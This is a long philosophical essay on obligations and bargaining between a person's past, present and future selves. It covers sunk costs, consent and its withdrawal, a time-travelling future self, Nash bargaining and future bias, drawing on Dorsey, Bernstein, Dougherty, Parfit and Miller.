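Bradley's result follows directly only from the top row. On the other five views, the younger self's loss is 4 whatever the collector does now, so the collector can't undermine her own reason, but she can't repay her younger self in those years either. On the time-of-object and later-time views, the benefit would arrive on opening day and go to the collector, who doesn't want it. So people who believe in repaying past selves face a problem whichever view they take. If opening the museum makes up for the loss, then once it opens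 there was no loss to make up for, and otherwise opening it isn't repayment.

This may be why Bradley can use Dorsey's principle without believing it. According to Choo, Bradley thinks concurrentism is the most plausible view for a desire theorist. Choo also cites Douglas Portmore and Owen King as arguing that the principle has odd consequences, and King as arguing that it conflicts with how researchers measure well-being. Under the principle, a psychologist might have to wait forty years to be sure how well someone's week had gone.

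Leaving the benefit undated would not solve Pettigrew's problem. He thinks that we benefit the dead by bringing about what they valued, and he need not say when the benefit occurs. But if the younger self is a party in her own right, and opening the museum benefits her enough to cancel what she lost, then on the whole she lost nothing, and the collector's reason disappears again, whenever the benefit occurred.

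### Thirst, part payment and fire

The argument may seem to prove too much. Thirst gives you a reason to drink a glass of water, and that reason disappears if you drink it and remains if you don't. Yet nobody thinks there is anything wrong with drinking water when you are thirsty.

The difference is that the water doesn't change what came before it. If you drink at noon, you were still thirsty at a minute to twelve, which is why it made sense to drink. On Dorsey's view, opening the museum makes it true that the younger self never suffered a loss. If her welfare had instead been 6 for ten years and then risen to 10 on opening day, the museum would be like the water, and the argument would fail.

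A more promising reply is that opening a museum rarely makes up for losing a partner. Suppose the opening adds only 2, so that the younger self ends up with 8. She has then lost 2 if the museum opens and 4 if it doesn't. Either way she made a sacrifice, so the principle that we should give some weight to the wishes of anyone who made a sacrifice for us still applies after the collector follows it.

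This doesn't help if she aims to pay back what her younger self lost. After the opening, the younger self is still short by 2, but the museum doesn't make up that part of the loss, so it can hardly be the collector's reason for opening it. The part the museum does make up is again a loss that, if she opens it, never occurred. With part payment, we can still hold that sacrifices deserve some consideration, but not that we should refund them.

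The collector could also state her reason as a conditional. If you unplug a smoking heater and no fire breaks out, you still had a reason to unplug it, because there would have been a fire if you hadn't. Similarly, the collector can say that if she gives up the museum, her younger self will have lost 4 for nothing. This is true whether or not she gives it up, so it doesn't depend on her decision in the way that caused the trouble.

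I think this answers the argument as set out above, but it changes the collector's reason from repaying her younger self for a loss to sparing her one. The sacrifice also no longer seems to matter. A second collector's younger self might have wanted a museum just as much but given up nothing for it. That younger self has 10 without the museum and 14 with it. Opening it would also make her better off by 4, so the second collector appears to have as much reason to open her museum as the first. Pettigrew's Beneficiary Principle requires a difference between them, since a past self's claim comes from her sacrifice.

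He could restore the difference by adding that the loss would have been for the collector's benefit. If a neighbour climbs up to mend your roof, you have more reason than a passer-by to hold the ladder, even though she won't fall if you hold it. But all the collector got from her younger self's sacrifice was a museum she doesn't want. The conditional reason works better for Blandine, whose past selves' hard work won her a place to study physics.

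Pettigrew's principle, as he states it, is also partly protected from Bradley's argument. His narrow definition of a sacrifice depends on what people had in mind at the time, so nothing the collector does now can turn a sacrifice into something else. But her younger self expected the museum to make it all worthwhile, so by Pettigrew's definition she was investing, and the collector owes her nothing. He avoids the argument only by giving no support to people who want to finish something because of what they have already given up for it, unless finishing was never meant to make up for what they gave up.

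A simpler way to keep the idea of a debt is to base it on what the younger self went through. An employee who gets her wages on Friday is no worse off for having worked all week, but her employer still has a reason to pay her, because she has done the work whether or not he pays. The collector could likewise say that she owes her younger self something for the lonely weekends and the break-up, which happened whatever the museum adds to the total. A defender of Bradley can reply that the employer agreed to pay, while the collector has made no agreement with anyone. She still needs some reason to think that these hardships create a debt. But acting on that reason would not remove it, so Bradley's argument is strongest against people who think we owe it to a past self to make good her net loss.

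### Making something of the past

*Prudence, Sunk Costs, and the Temporally Extended Self* offers a way for later acts to bear on the past without any debts between selves. Kauppinen imagines a lawyer, Jerry, who can take a job helping immigrants or one helping inner-city youths, many of whom have problems with drink and drugs, as he once did. He would do equally well, be equally happy and do as much good in either. Kauppinen thinks Jerry may still reasonably count it in favour of working with the youths that his worst years would then have been good for something. He thinks this holds even if both jobs came with a pill that made Jerry forget those years, so the reason can't be that Jerry would feel better about them.

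Kathy is a biologist who has led a successful nine-year campaign against feeding cattle a corporation's genetically modified corn, which harms them. The corporation now offers her a private laboratory if she gives up the campaign. If she accepts, clever publicity will soon undo the campaign's achievements. Anybody in her position would have a moral reason to refuse. Kauppinen thinks Kathy also has a self-interested reason, since accepting would wreck her own achievement.

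Kauppinen explains both cases by what he calls teleological significance, which is roughly what an action or event contributes to someone's success as an agent with long-term aims. How good a stretch of your life is for you depends partly on how much your actions then help you reach your aims, including aims you adopt only later. The more effort and skill you put in, the more it matters whether you succeed. Kauppinen compares Ellie, who finds a complete dinosaur skeleton after careful planning and two weeks of hard digging, with Florence, who gets one because a stray dog keeps bringing her bones at a bar. Success does more for Ellie's life than for Florence's.

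So Kauppinen agrees with Dorsey that later events can affect how well things went earlier, and anyone who finds that incredible will reject both accounts. But Dorsey thinks the museum would be good for the younger self because she wanted it, while Kauppinen thinks it would be good for the collector's past because her work then would have led to something worthwhile. On Kauppinen's account the weekends of work count, but it is hard to see why the break-up should, since losing a partner takes no effort or skill. The aim also has to be worth pursuing. Kauppinen contrasts finding a cheap way to make solar cells with copying out a celebrity gossip site by hand, and a yo-yo museum presumably falls somewhere in between.

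Someone might turn Bradley's argument against Kauppinen, since the collector's reason to open the museum would be that her work will otherwise have gone to waste, and if she opens it, it hasn't. But Kauppinen can give the answer about the fire without changing his view. He doesn't think she owes anybody a repayment, so he doesn't need a loss that came first. Her reason is that her life, including those ten years, will have gone better if the work leads to something. He can also accept that the collector who gave up nothing has a similar reason, provided she worked as hard.

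The collector can also get this benefit without opening the museum, since old efforts can serve a new aim, as Jerry's drinking years would. If she has learned to raise money and manage builders, she could use those skills in a project she now cares about.

### Sunk costs

Economists object that the collector's ten years are gone whatever she does, so she should ask only which option is better from now on. Otherwise she commits the sunk cost fallacy by letting costs she can't recover influence her choice.

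Kauppinen agrees that there is such a fallacy. Suppose you buy a $120 ticket for one band, and on the day someone gives you a free ticket for a band you would much rather see. It would be irrational to go to the worse concert to avoid wasting the $120. But he points out that standard decision theory doesn't explain why. It requires only that your preferences be coherent, and you can coherently prefer using your ticket at the worse concert to wasting it and going to the better one. To explain the mistake, we have to say that you have no good reason for this preference.

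On his account, a past investment is a sunk cost if and only if nothing you can do, now or later, will make a noteworthy difference to its value for you. Using the ticket doesn't make buying it a better investment. Buying it was hardly pursuing an aim, so almost no success or failure is at stake. The museum is different because whether it opens affects what ten years of work amounted to, so if he is right about significance, the cost isn't entirely sunk.

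This could become an excuse for never giving anything up, since people who keep spending on a failing project usually think they are rescuing what they have spent. Kauppinen limits it by requiring sufficient evidence. If you are sure that a relationship won't improve, you should end it, however hard you have worked on it. If the collector has good evidence that the museum will close within months for lack of visitors, she can't appeal to her ten years either.

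Doody, in *The Sunk Cost "Fallacy" Is Not a Fallacy*, defends honouring sunk costs but does not claim that doing so improves the past. For him, honouring a sunk cost means continuing with something you would drop if you had not already paid for it. For example, you have a $100 opera ticket, but on the night you would rather stay at home. You would stay if you had found the ticket in the street, but because you bought it, you feel that you should go.

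We don't always feel this pressure. Suppose you ask a clerk at the ticket booth to change a $1000 bill, and the clerk accidentally gives you an opera ticket in place of one of the $100 bills. You are $100 poorer and have a ticket, as before, but you probably feel no pressure to go. Or suppose you rent an expensive raincoat for a camping trip because the forecast is bad, but the sun shines all weekend. You don't feel that you should wear the raincoat.

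Doody explains the difference with what he calls diachronic misfortune. You suffer it when your choices lead to an outcome you think is worse than one you could have reached by choosing differently. This can happen without any irrationality, since a sensible bet can lose. But we like to be able to tell a plausible story in which we haven't suffered it. If you go to the opera, people can suppose that you wanted to go all along, but if you stay at home, you have obviously wasted $100. Wearing the raincoat hides nothing, because everyone can see that it isn't raining. The clerk's mistake reveals nothing about what you wanted or expected, so you have no change of heart or failed prediction to hide.

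He thinks social creatures have good reason to care about such stories, because people who lose bets or keep changing their minds make less attractive teammates. The audience for these stories may include yourself. He cites several experiments in which people honoured sunk costs much less when it was clear to everyone that further investment would be worse than never having invested, though he admits the evidence is scant.

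*If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality* (Doody, 2019) uses the same idea to explain why some changes of mind look irrational even if each choice made sense at the time. Suppose that on a game show you put a $50 voucher in one of two boxes, one holding a beach holiday and the other a skiing holiday, and then choose a box to keep. You put the voucher with the beach holiday, which you slightly prefer, but then suddenly fancy skiing and take the other box. This looks foolish. It looks much less foolish if you lose the voucher because you had to guess which box held the holiday you wanted and the roll of a die went against you. You lost a bet in both cases, but only in the first could you have hidden the loss, by sticking with the beach holiday. Doody suggests that what we care about at the moment of choosing can explain why there seems to be a rule binding us to our earlier choices.

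If this is right, the collector may have a reason to open the museum, because she would then look like someone who wanted a museum and got one. She would still have this reason after acting on it, since opening the museum would hide her change of heart without undoing it. The reason would be weak if all her friends already knew how much yo-yos bored her. Doody also considers whether he has changed the subject. A large reward can make it rational to poke yourself in the eye, but this doesn't show that the act itself has any merit. The same worry applies to the museum, since the collector would be protecting her own reputation and her younger self would get nothing out of it. Bradley could accept that she has this reason, since he denies only that her younger self's sacrifices give her one.

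## A visitor from the future: whose wishes count, and who can bargain

The yo-yo collector wanted to do something for a younger self who could no longer ask for anything. In a story by Bernstein, a future version of you arrives and insists that you do something you don't want to do, such as get a tattoo or quit your job. You are completely certain that the visitor is you. If you won't agree to the tattoo, the visitor will use physical force.

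If a stranger did this, you could appeal to your right to decide what happens to your own body. Bernstein thinks this right can't settle the matter, because the visitor is also you. She considers three answers: the visitor's wishes prevail, yours do, or neither person's do.

If the past is fixed, you may be able to tell from the visitor's arm how the quarrel ends. A visitor who has never had a tattoo will fail for some ordinary reason, as Tim failed to kill his grandfather. A visitor who got the tattoo today will remember being in your place and losing. The outcome doesn't show who is in the right, since people often get away with things they have no right to do. Bernstein also allows for a past that can change. On van Inwagen's model, the visitor would presumably keep the body and memories of the first run of events, as Bianca keeps her memories, so forcing a tattoo on you would leave the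 visitor's own arm bare.

### What the visitor knows

The visitor may know things you don't. In Bernstein's example, the tattoo will give you great pleasure and start conversations that lead to friendships with like-minded people. If so, she says, it seems wise to follow the future self's wishes.

But this is mainly a reason to listen to the visitor. Once they have told you about the friendships, you can weigh them against your dislike of tattoos. If you still refuse, your disagreement is no longer about the facts. Force is easier to justify when there is no time to explain. If the visitor pulls you out of the path of a bus you haven't seen, you have no complaint, because you would have wanted this if you had known. With the tattoo, you have heard everything and still refused. If the past can change, the visitor's information may also be out of date, since they know only how things went the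 first time and the friendships might not form again.

Bernstein tests the appeal to knowledge with a harder case. Some philosophers hold that a fully rational person with no mental illness has the right to end his own life. Suppose Joe is such a person, and his future self travels back to remove him from existence. Future Joe knows that an apocalypse is near and that the younger Joe's life will be full of suffering. If greater knowledge settled whose wishes prevail, future Joe would be entitled to do this. Bernstein thinks he isn't, whatever he knows. She concludes that hindsight doesn't necessarily override the younger self's wishes in milder cases, such as the tattoo, either.

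Her verdict seems right, but the case differs from an ordinary decision about one's own life. If the past is fixed, Future Joe will fail. If it can change in the way van Inwagen describes, he will succeed, and the Joe who wanted to die will survive killing the Joe who wanted to live. We may object because this looks so much like killing somebody else.

Elsewhere in the same paper, Bernstein discusses a traveller whose time machine arrives with a bang. The noise distracts a woman who would otherwise have noticed her future husband, so their daughter Jane is never born. Bernstein denies that the traveller has murdered Jane in the usual sense, and thinks he had no duty to make sure her parents conceived her. By the same reasoning, Future Joe would wrong no younger self if he went back far enough and kept his parents apart. The younger Joe's protection must therefore come from the fact that he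 already exists and can refuse.

### Two selves with equal standing

Someone could also hold that neither self's wishes prevail. The time of the visit feels like the present to both you and the traveller, so perhaps both of you can claim the authority of a present self. Bernstein compares this to peer disagreement, in which two equally competent people with the same evidence reach different conclusions. Each can give the other's view equal weight, more weight than their own, or no independent weight. She leaves the choice to specialists.

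The comparison doesn't fit well. Peers have the same evidence, while the visitor has lived through years that you haven't. Peers also disagree about what is true. If two friends add up a restaurant bill and get different totals, each has some reason to suspect a mistake, because there is a correct total. You and the visitor could agree on every fact about the tattoo and still want different things. Giving equal weight to one wish in favour and one against also leaves you without a decision, unless you can compare their strength on a common scale. Pettigrew's average needs such a scale too.

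### Taking back consent

The remaining answer is that your wishes prevail because you, not the traveller, are the present self. Bernstein supports this with a case that doesn't involve time travel. On Tuesday you tell a friend to tattoo you on Thursday no matter what, because you always get scared at the last minute. On Thursday you beg her not to, and she should stop despite what you said on Tuesday.

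Bernstein takes the principle from the philosopher Tom Dougherty, who asks why people can take back their consent. In *Fickle consent* (2013), Dougherty describes Alfred, who has long wanted an earring and has finally arranged for a friend to pierce his ear. That morning he decides he isn't cool enough and calls it off. The friend knows that Alfred always loses his nerve and then regains it, so Alfred will later say that it would have been fine to go ahead, but it would still be wrong to pierce his ear.

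Dougherty says the principle doesn't cover binding contracts, such as a lease that the landlord can't cancel at will. It also requires the person who refuses to be in a fit state of mind. If the sirens' song had driven Odysseus mad, his crew could ignore his pleas and leave him tied to the mast. Andy Egan thought of a harder case, in which the song leaves its listeners calm and rational but changes what they want, so that they choose to stay and listen. Dougherty thinks the crew would then have to untie Odysseus, but when he asked for a show of hands at a philosophy conference, the audience voted 27 to 10 that the crew could keep him tied up. You might worry that something has changed what your visitor wants in a similar way over the years.

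Bernstein extends the principle from past consent to the visitor's consent, so that the consent of whoever isn't the time traveller prevails. Alfred's case supports her, since his friend has to respect his refusal even though the friend can foresee his later approval. But Dougherty mostly leaves future consent aside, because many people doubt that it exists. His explanation of why people can take back their consent also supports Bernstein's extension less than one might expect.

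He first rejects some simpler explanations. Respect for autonomy isn't enough, because Alfred would be governing himself whether his past or his present decision prevailed. The present can't simply have special authority either, because if Alfred promises to help you move house, he can't release himself by changing his mind.

Dougherty also rejects the idea that each stage of a person has independent moral standing, which would mean that no stage can consent for another. He imagines Jessica, who has just taken up hipster fashion and asks for a trendy tattoo that she will later regret. If she will enjoy it for long enough, it seems permissible to give it to her. But if her later self had independent standing, the tattooist would be marking someone who never agreed. Promises would also make no sense, because one person can't create an obligation for another by promising on their behalf. This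 counts against treating you and the visitor as two unrelated people, each with a veto over the same life.

His own explanation is that we are better off with a rule that people can take back their consent than with a rule that their first decision is final. He grants that a final first decision would sometimes be useful, since it would get Alfred his earring. But people gain evidence over time, and their values tend to improve. A rash permission can also do more harm than a missed opportunity. For example, Antonio, deeply in love, tells his boyfriend that he may enter Antonio's home whenever he likes, and soon afterwards they become bitter enemies. People who want to bind themselves can do so in other ways. Alfred could promise to mow his enemy's lawn for a year if he backs out.

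The rule that people can take back their consent is also easier to follow. You can ask someone whether they agree now, but to know whether they agreed last month, and on what conditions, you have to rely on their memory and yours. That uncertainty would make it easier to misunderstand a refusal, or to pretend to have misunderstood it.

These reasons favour the visitor at least as much as they favour you, because the visitor has more evidence and has had longer to revise their values. Dougherty says that a rule based on future consent would often be hard to use because the future is difficult to predict, but anyone can ask the visitor. When Alfred calls off his appointment, he is both the present self and the older self, so his case can't show whether his refusal counts because he is the present self or because he is the older one. With the visitor, the present self and the older self are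 separate, and Dougherty's argument from experience supports the older one.

A simpler reason for Bernstein's answer is that the tattoo would be on your arm. Alfred has the same ear on the day he makes the appointment and the day he cancels it, but you and the visitor have separate bodies, and only yours would be tattooed. The usual rule that people decide what others may do to their bodies seems to apply, even if the visitor is you in every sense that matters for personal identity. The visitor can reply that your arm will become theirs, but Jessica's arm will also belong to her later self, and we let Jessica decide.

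You may have the right to refuse even if refusing is foolish. Bernstein's original question was whose consent counts, but her remark that it seems wise to defer to a self who knows more is about what makes a good decision. What the visitor knows about the friendships can affect whether you should agree, but it doesn't give the visitor any right to force you.

This distinction also applies to Pettigrew's average over selves. Dougherty considers a rule on which you may touch someone's person or property only if they consent "overall", counting all their past and present consents and refusals. He rejects it because the result would be hard to work out, so people couldn't predict how others would treat them. Pettigrew's formula combines the wishes of many selves in a similar way. It may help Blandine choose between the band and the university, but a tattooist needs to know only whether the client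 consents now.

Bernstein concludes that the visitor's demand is a special case of the ordinary disagreement between earlier and later stages of one person. She thinks the same about the risks of time travel. A traveller who arrives too loudly may prevent someone's birth, but so may anyone who delays a stranger in traffic. The comparison works well for consent, because Alfred's friend has to decide how much foreseen approval counts, and no time travel is involved. It fails for force, because earlier selves often force things on later ones, as Jessica does with her tattoo and dieters do by having their jaws wired shut, but later selves can't force anything on earlier ones without time travel.

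### Threats across time

A visitor who can use force can also threaten it, so the two selves can bargain. In ordinary life a later self has no such power, so some people deny that a person's selves face a real prisoner's dilemma. Ainslie, in *A Selectionist View of the Ego*, agrees that a later self can never literally retaliate, but he thinks that losing trust in oneself has the same effect.

In *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* (2017), Thoma reports another version of the objection, which the philosopher of action Michael Bratman made in 1995. He argued that nobody can cooperate with an earlier self who is already gone. Thoma doesn't think this settles the matter. People sometimes keep assurances to the dead, and David Gauthier, who wrote about when it is rational to keep one's word, at least seems committed to recommending that they do.

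Her own objection depends on how separate the selves are. If they are separate agents, the later one is like a farmer who takes a break halfway through his harvest and comes back to find that his neighbour has finished the job without asking and expects help in return. Helping might be nice, but the farmer isn't irrational if he doesn't.

If the selves are one agent, she has changed her mind. Suppose the farmer did promise to help, but before he can, the neighbour takes a dislike to him and would now rather harvest alone. It would be bizarre for the farmer to insist on helping. The comparison with cooperation works only if a later self is close enough to the earlier one to regard the earlier self's resolution as her own, but not so close that her new wishes replace the old ones. Thoma doesn't see how both could be true.

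The visit removes both halves of this difficulty. The older self is there to agree or refuse for herself, and the younger self still has her wishes and can speak up for them. They can make a deal much as two farmers can. Their deal would depend on what each could do to the other if the talks failed.

This example is the author's own, with invented figures. A woman has 100 units of savings, which she can spend at thirty or leave for herself at sixty. For simplicity, suppose each self cares only about what she herself spends and values every unit equally.

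The mathematician John Nash proposed a solution to bargaining problems of this kind in 1950. It requires two pieces of information. One is the range of results that the parties could reach together. The other is the disagreement point, which is what each of them gets if they fail to agree. Nash's solution is the result that makes the product of the two parties' gains over the disagreement point as large as possible. If the younger self gets *x* and the older self gets the rest, and they would get *d*₁ and *d*₂ without an agreement, the product is

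$$(x - d_1)(100 - x - d_2)$$

This is largest when *x* = (100 + *d*₁ − *d*₂)/2, so each party gets what she would have had without an agreement, plus half of the remainder. Nash proved that no other solution meets all four of these conditions: neither party could do better without the other doing worse; parties in identical positions do equally well; the units in which we measure each party's utility don't affect the result; and removing options that the parties would not have chosen doesn't change it.

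In ordinary life, the younger self can spend all 100 units and the older self cannot stop her. The disagreement point is therefore (100, 0). The formula gives the younger self 100, which is what she would have had anyway, so there is nothing to bargain over.

Now suppose the sixty-year-old arrives in a time machine and can burn 60 units of the younger self's share. If the talks fail, the younger self will have 40 and the older self nothing, so the disagreement point is (40, 0). An agreement would save the other 60 units, which the two selves split equally, leaving the younger with 70 and the older with 30. Each gains 30, so the product of their gains is 900. If they agreed on 80 and 20, or on 60 and 40, the product would be only 800.

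| What the visitor can destroy | Disagreement point | Younger self gets | Older self gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nothing** | (100, 0) | 100 | 0 |
| **60 units** | (40, 0) | 70 | 30 |
| **Everything** | (0, 0) | 50 | 50 |

The older self gets half of whatever she can destroy, without having to destroy anything.

This assumes she would carry out her threat. She gains nothing by burning the money, so the younger self may call her bluff. The threat is even less believable if the older self cares about her younger self. Suppose she values each unit her younger self spends at half a unit. Letting the younger self keep everything is then worth 50 to her, while burning 60 units is worth only 20. So the more the two selves care about each other, the less they can threaten each other. If each cared equally about both parts of the life, each would value every way of dividing the full 100 units at 100,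 and they would have no conflict.

The type of time travel matters here too. If the past is fixed, the visitor already knows how much money reached her, and the talks can only lead to that amount. If the past can change, she can take her 30 units in cash and stay. But if she asks the younger self to save them, they will go to the sixty-year-old of the second run, and the visitor will have bargained on someone else's behalf. The selves in the thirty years between, who took no part in the bargaining, may also spend the savings.

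Most people who save for old age do so without a visitor threatening them. Under the example's assumptions they would save nothing, so the assumption that each self cares only about herself must be wrong about them. The 70 to 30 split also wouldn't show how much anyone ought to save, because the visitor's share increases with the amount the visitor can burn.

### An agreement that nobody makes

Donald Bruckner, discussed earlier as a defender of past desires, uses the idea of a bargain without the threats. Some philosophers hold that principles of justice are those that people's representatives would agree on in an imagined situation before any moral rules exist. Bruckner applies this idea to a single life. He imagines representatives of a person's conflicting selves who must settle on principles before any rules of prudence exist, and he holds that the principles they would agree on are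 principles of prudence.

The talks are imagined, so a representative can speak for the later self even though she can't reach back from the future. The starting conditions now set the disagreement point, as the visitor's threat did in the example. In real life the younger self holds all the money, which makes the disagreement point (100, 0). A theorist who thinks it unfair for the younger self to profit from having come first can stipulate that neither representative may take anything without the other's agreement. The disagreement point is then (0, 0), and Nash's solution gives each self 50, the same split as when the visitor can burn everything, but without any threat.

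Bruckner's own approach, which Moreno calls Minimax Regret in *The (Im)possibility of Prudence*, doesn't use Nash's product. As that rule is usually defined, a self's regret under an option is the most she could have got under any option minus what she gets, and the rule picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. If the younger self gets *x* of the 100 units, her regret is 100 − *x* and the older self's is *x*. The larger of the two is smallest when *x* is 50, so in this simple case the rule agrees with Nash's solution from a disagreement point of (0, 0).

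According to Moreno, accepting the rule means giving up transitivity, the requirement that if one life is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, then the first is better than the third. This invented example shows how that can happen, using numbers for levels of well-being.

| | In youth | In middle age | In old age |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Life A** | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| **Life B** | 2 | 7 | 2 |
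| **Life C** | 4 | 4 | 4 |

If the choice is between A and B, the largest regret under A is 2 and the largest under B is 3, so the rule favours A. Between B and C, the largest regret is 2 under B and 3 under C, so it favours B. But between A and C, the old self's regret under A is 4, while no self's regret under C is more than 1, so the rule favours C. The pairwise rankings therefore form a cycle. A defender can say that we shouldn't expect a ranking, since a self's regret depends on what else she could have had. But the cycle is awkward for anyone who wants to know which of the three lives to aim for.

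Deciding which selves get a representative is also difficult. Moreno points out that most theories of prudence compare only lives of the same length. Suppose you are choosing between a dangerous career that will probably kill you at fifty and a safe one that will take you to eighty. If your seventy-year-old self has a representative, the safe career gains support on behalf of someone who will probably exist only if you choose it. If that self has no representative, you decide whether she will exist without anyone speaking for her.

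Moreno compares this with population ethics, which asks how to rank possible populations that differ in size and in how well people's lives go. Gustaf Arrhenius proved that no ranking of populations can meet all of certain conditions that each look reasonable. Moreno proves that one of Arrhenius's theorems also applies to lives, with stages of a life in place of people. This is a problem for every theory that adds up or balances the stages of a life, including Pettigrew's, and not only for Bruckner.

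Even if the representatives reached a clear result, the person who has to act on it might not care. A contract that nobody made can't bind anyone the way a real promise does. Thoma makes a related objection to Edward McClennen, who argues that a person should stick to a plan when doing so leaves some of her selves better off and none worse off. Thoma replies that if a person doesn't care about her past or future preferences, a demand to cater to them can't come from instrumental rationality, which concerns how well people pursue the ends they have when they choose. She allows that the demand could be a rational requirement of some other kind. Bruckner could say the same of his principles, and give up the claim that anyone who ignores them is failing by her own standards.

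Moreno describes Vaughn Huckfeldt's similar view that prudence depends on each person's own commitments and has no universal standard. Moreno objects that if someone wants all her future selves to suffer, her life will still go worse for her if she gets her wish. This makes it plausible that some facts about prudence don't depend on what a person cares about at the time, but it doesn't show that those facts come from an imagined agreement.

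The comparison with justice may be the weakest part of the proposal. Contract theorists want the parties to have a fair starting position because one person's gain doesn't make up for another's loss. Moreno notes that within a life it can, because the same person experiences both. Suppose a dental treatment would cost you 15 units of well-being this year and give you 10 in each of the next three. You would lose 15 and gain 30, and nearly everyone would call the treatment prudent. But if each year has its own representative, the largest regret is 15 with the treatment and only 10 without it, so you should refuse it under Minimax Regret. If one representative speaks for all three later years, the largest regret without the treatment is 30, so you should accept it.

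## An operation in the past that the patient has yet to undergo

Bruckner's representatives count a year of pain the same whichever self has it. Most of us don't see our own lives like that, because we mind a pain much less once it is over. In *Rationality and Time*, Parfit imagines waking up in a hospital where surgeons can't use anaesthetics. After each operation, a drug makes the patient forget the last few hours, so he can't tell whether he has had his. The nurse has confused him with another patient. Either he had a ten-hour operation yesterday or he will have a one-hour operation later today. He hopes he had the ten-hour operation, although his life would then contain nine more hours of pain.

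Parfit includes the drug to make the comparison fair. Whether the pain is past or still to come, the patient has only a belief about it and some ability to imagine it. In another version, the patient remembers suffering yesterday but not for how long. Either he suffered for five hours and the operation is over, or he suffered for two and has one more to come, and he again hopes it was five.

This is future bias, the preference, other things equal, for one's pains to be in the past and one's pleasures in the future. Parfit's own bias is extreme. He thinks he would feel no distress at all if someone reminded him of a forgotten month of agony ten years ago.

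If it is right to give past pain no weight, past selves have less to bargain with. Blandine's musician self couldn't appeal to the tedium of practising, and the yo-yo collector's younger self couldn't appeal to her lonely weekends. But this follows only if those pains were Blandine's and the collector's own. If a friend spent a miserable night looking after you, you don't owe her less because the night is over.

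Kristie Miller's *What Time-travel Teaches Us About Future-Bias* (2021) quotes another of Parfit's examples, in which an exile hears that his dying mother faces months of suffering. The next day he learns that she has already suffered through them and died. Parfit says this would not console him, so he seems to regard his own past self differently from his mother. The contrast may be weaker than he thought, since Miller and three colleagues found in 2020 that people also prefer other people's pain to be in the past.

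### Earlier by the calendar, later by the wristwatch

Arthur Prior suggested in 1959 that the structure of time explains and justifies attitudes such as relief. To test this, Miller distinguishes three senses in which an event can be past. An event is absolutely past if it was once present and no longer is, where being present is a special status that passes from one moment to the next. It is objectively past if it is earlier than now, whether or not any moment has that special status. It is subjectively past if it comes earlier in someone's personal time, the order in which they live through events. For people who never travel in time, an event that is past in one sense is past in all three.

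Suppose a company offers you a trip 300 years into the past. If you leave tomorrow, a filling will expand on the way, and you will need three hours of very painful surgery when you arrive. If you leave the day after, your teeth will be fine. The surgery would take place centuries before today, so if it were rational to ignore past pain, you could rationally be indifferent between the trips. Miller expects you to wait a day, and to think it irrational to prefer leaving tomorrow.

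Perhaps past pains matter, but less than future ones. In Miller's next case, you need surgery whichever day you leave, and you can have it either 300 years ago or tomorrow before you set off. Both operations last three hours and are equally painful and safe. If an earlier date made a pain matter even slightly less, you should prefer the surgery 300 years ago, but Miller expects you not to care. In *Rationality and Time Bias* (2025), Podgorski gives a patient the choice between one painful hour tomorrow and two in the Middle Ages. The patient would be making a mistake if she boarded the machine relieved that her operation was long over.

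These cases use time travel only to separate the order in which events happen from the order in which the traveller goes through them. The two orders match in ordinary life, and separating them lets us see which one we care about. The answer can therefore apply to people who never travel. The cases don't rely on the traveller being able to help or harm an earlier self.

Some philosophers think that nobody could travel back in a world where time really passes, for instance because there would be no past to go to. If they are right, the traveller's surgery would not be absolutely past, so the cases would not refute the view that absolute pastness justifies the bias. Miller replies that the cases still show that we respond to whether the pain lies ahead of the person who will feel it. Podgorski allows that this response could be mistaken, and that we ought to care about whether the pain is past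 by the calendar. But he finds little support for that, because no theory of time explains why a pain should matter less once it is past.

If only the present exists, past and future pains are equally unreal. On van Inwagen's growing block, only the future is unreal, which would be a reason to care more about past pains. A shrinking block, in which the future is real and the past is not, would better support a bias toward the future, but almost nobody believes in one. On some theories, a past pain still exists but no longer hurts. Miller points out that even someone without the bias would then give that pain no weight, so there would be no bias to justify.

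### Pains that the traveller has already had

So far the verdicts fit the idea that we may discount a pain once we have lived through it. To test this idea, Miller needs a pain that is over but that the sufferer can still do something about, so here the time machine must be able to influence earlier events.

You vividly remember three hours of dental surgery in your youth. You can go back and slip tiny machines into your younger self's drink, which will repair the teeth painlessly. Miller would do it, and thinks it would be irrational to prefer not to. You might go only to get rid of the memory, so in a second version you keep the memory, though it is now false, and Miller would still go.

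Both versions need a past that can change, and if it changes, the younger self you spare may be someone else, as in Bianca's case. Miller's better test keeps the past fixed. You can take the tiny machines back in time together with a device that implants a false memory of surgery, or take neither. If you take both, the surgery you remember never happened. Miller would take both, although she would feel no better for it.

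Her last case is about discounting past pain only partly. Experimenters hurt you yesterday, and you have temporarily forgotten how much. If you accept one unit of pain tomorrow, they will travel back and ensure that you had five units yesterday. If you refuse, you will have had seven. Miller would accept, which gives a total of six units instead of seven.

This case counts only against discounts of more than half. Suppose each unit of past pain matters *d* times as much to you as a unit of future pain. The pain then weighs 5*d* + 1 if you accept and 7*d* if you refuse, so you should refuse only if *d* is less than one half. Someone who discounts past pain by a fifth would accept, as Miller does. Smaller reductions in past pain would test milder discounts, but refusing them would less obviously be a mistake.

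She expects people to disagree about these cases, and some do. Dorsey thinks few people would have surgery today to undo a worse operation yesterday. Parfit says we would "undoubtedly" make our pain the longer one in the past if we could. Latham, Miller, Norton and Tarsney tested a similar choice in 2020. Participants imagined that if they took one more electric shock, they would have had 9,999 in the past, and if they refused it, they would have had 10,001. Fewer people showed future bias when they could choose than when they only stated a preference, but most still refused the shock. Miller suspects that a difference of two shocks in ten thousand seems negligible, and that smaller totals would change the result.

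### Pains that nobody can prevent

Another possible justification for discounting the past is that we can't affect it. Miller replies with an example of a future event that you can't affect either. God has arranged for you to have a pleasure worth 200, whatever you do. She thinks you should prefer this to a pleasure worth 199 that you could bring about yourself. If you were justified in discounting whatever you can't affect, the 200 could be worth less to you than the 199.

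Parfit makes the same point with prisoners who know that their captors will torture them later today. They don't think the torture is as good as over just because it is inevitable. A defender of future bias could say that an attitude only has to suit most cases, and that we can usually affect the future and never the past. Parfit answers that the same defence would excuse caring more about pain next week than pain next year, because we have less time to prevent the nearer pain. Many defenders of future bias think that preference is irrational.

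Here is how the four justifications fare on Miller's verdicts.

| Why a past pain might matter less | Test | Does it justify the discount? |
|---|---|---|
| **It was present and no longer is** | Surgery 300 years ago that you have yet to undergo | No |
| **It is earlier than now** | The same surgery | No |
| **You have already lived through it** | Sparing your younger self; one unit of pain tomorrow for two fewer yesterday | Not by itself, if you share her intuitions |
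| **You can't affect it** | A future pleasure that nobody can prevent | Not by itself, if you share her intuitions |

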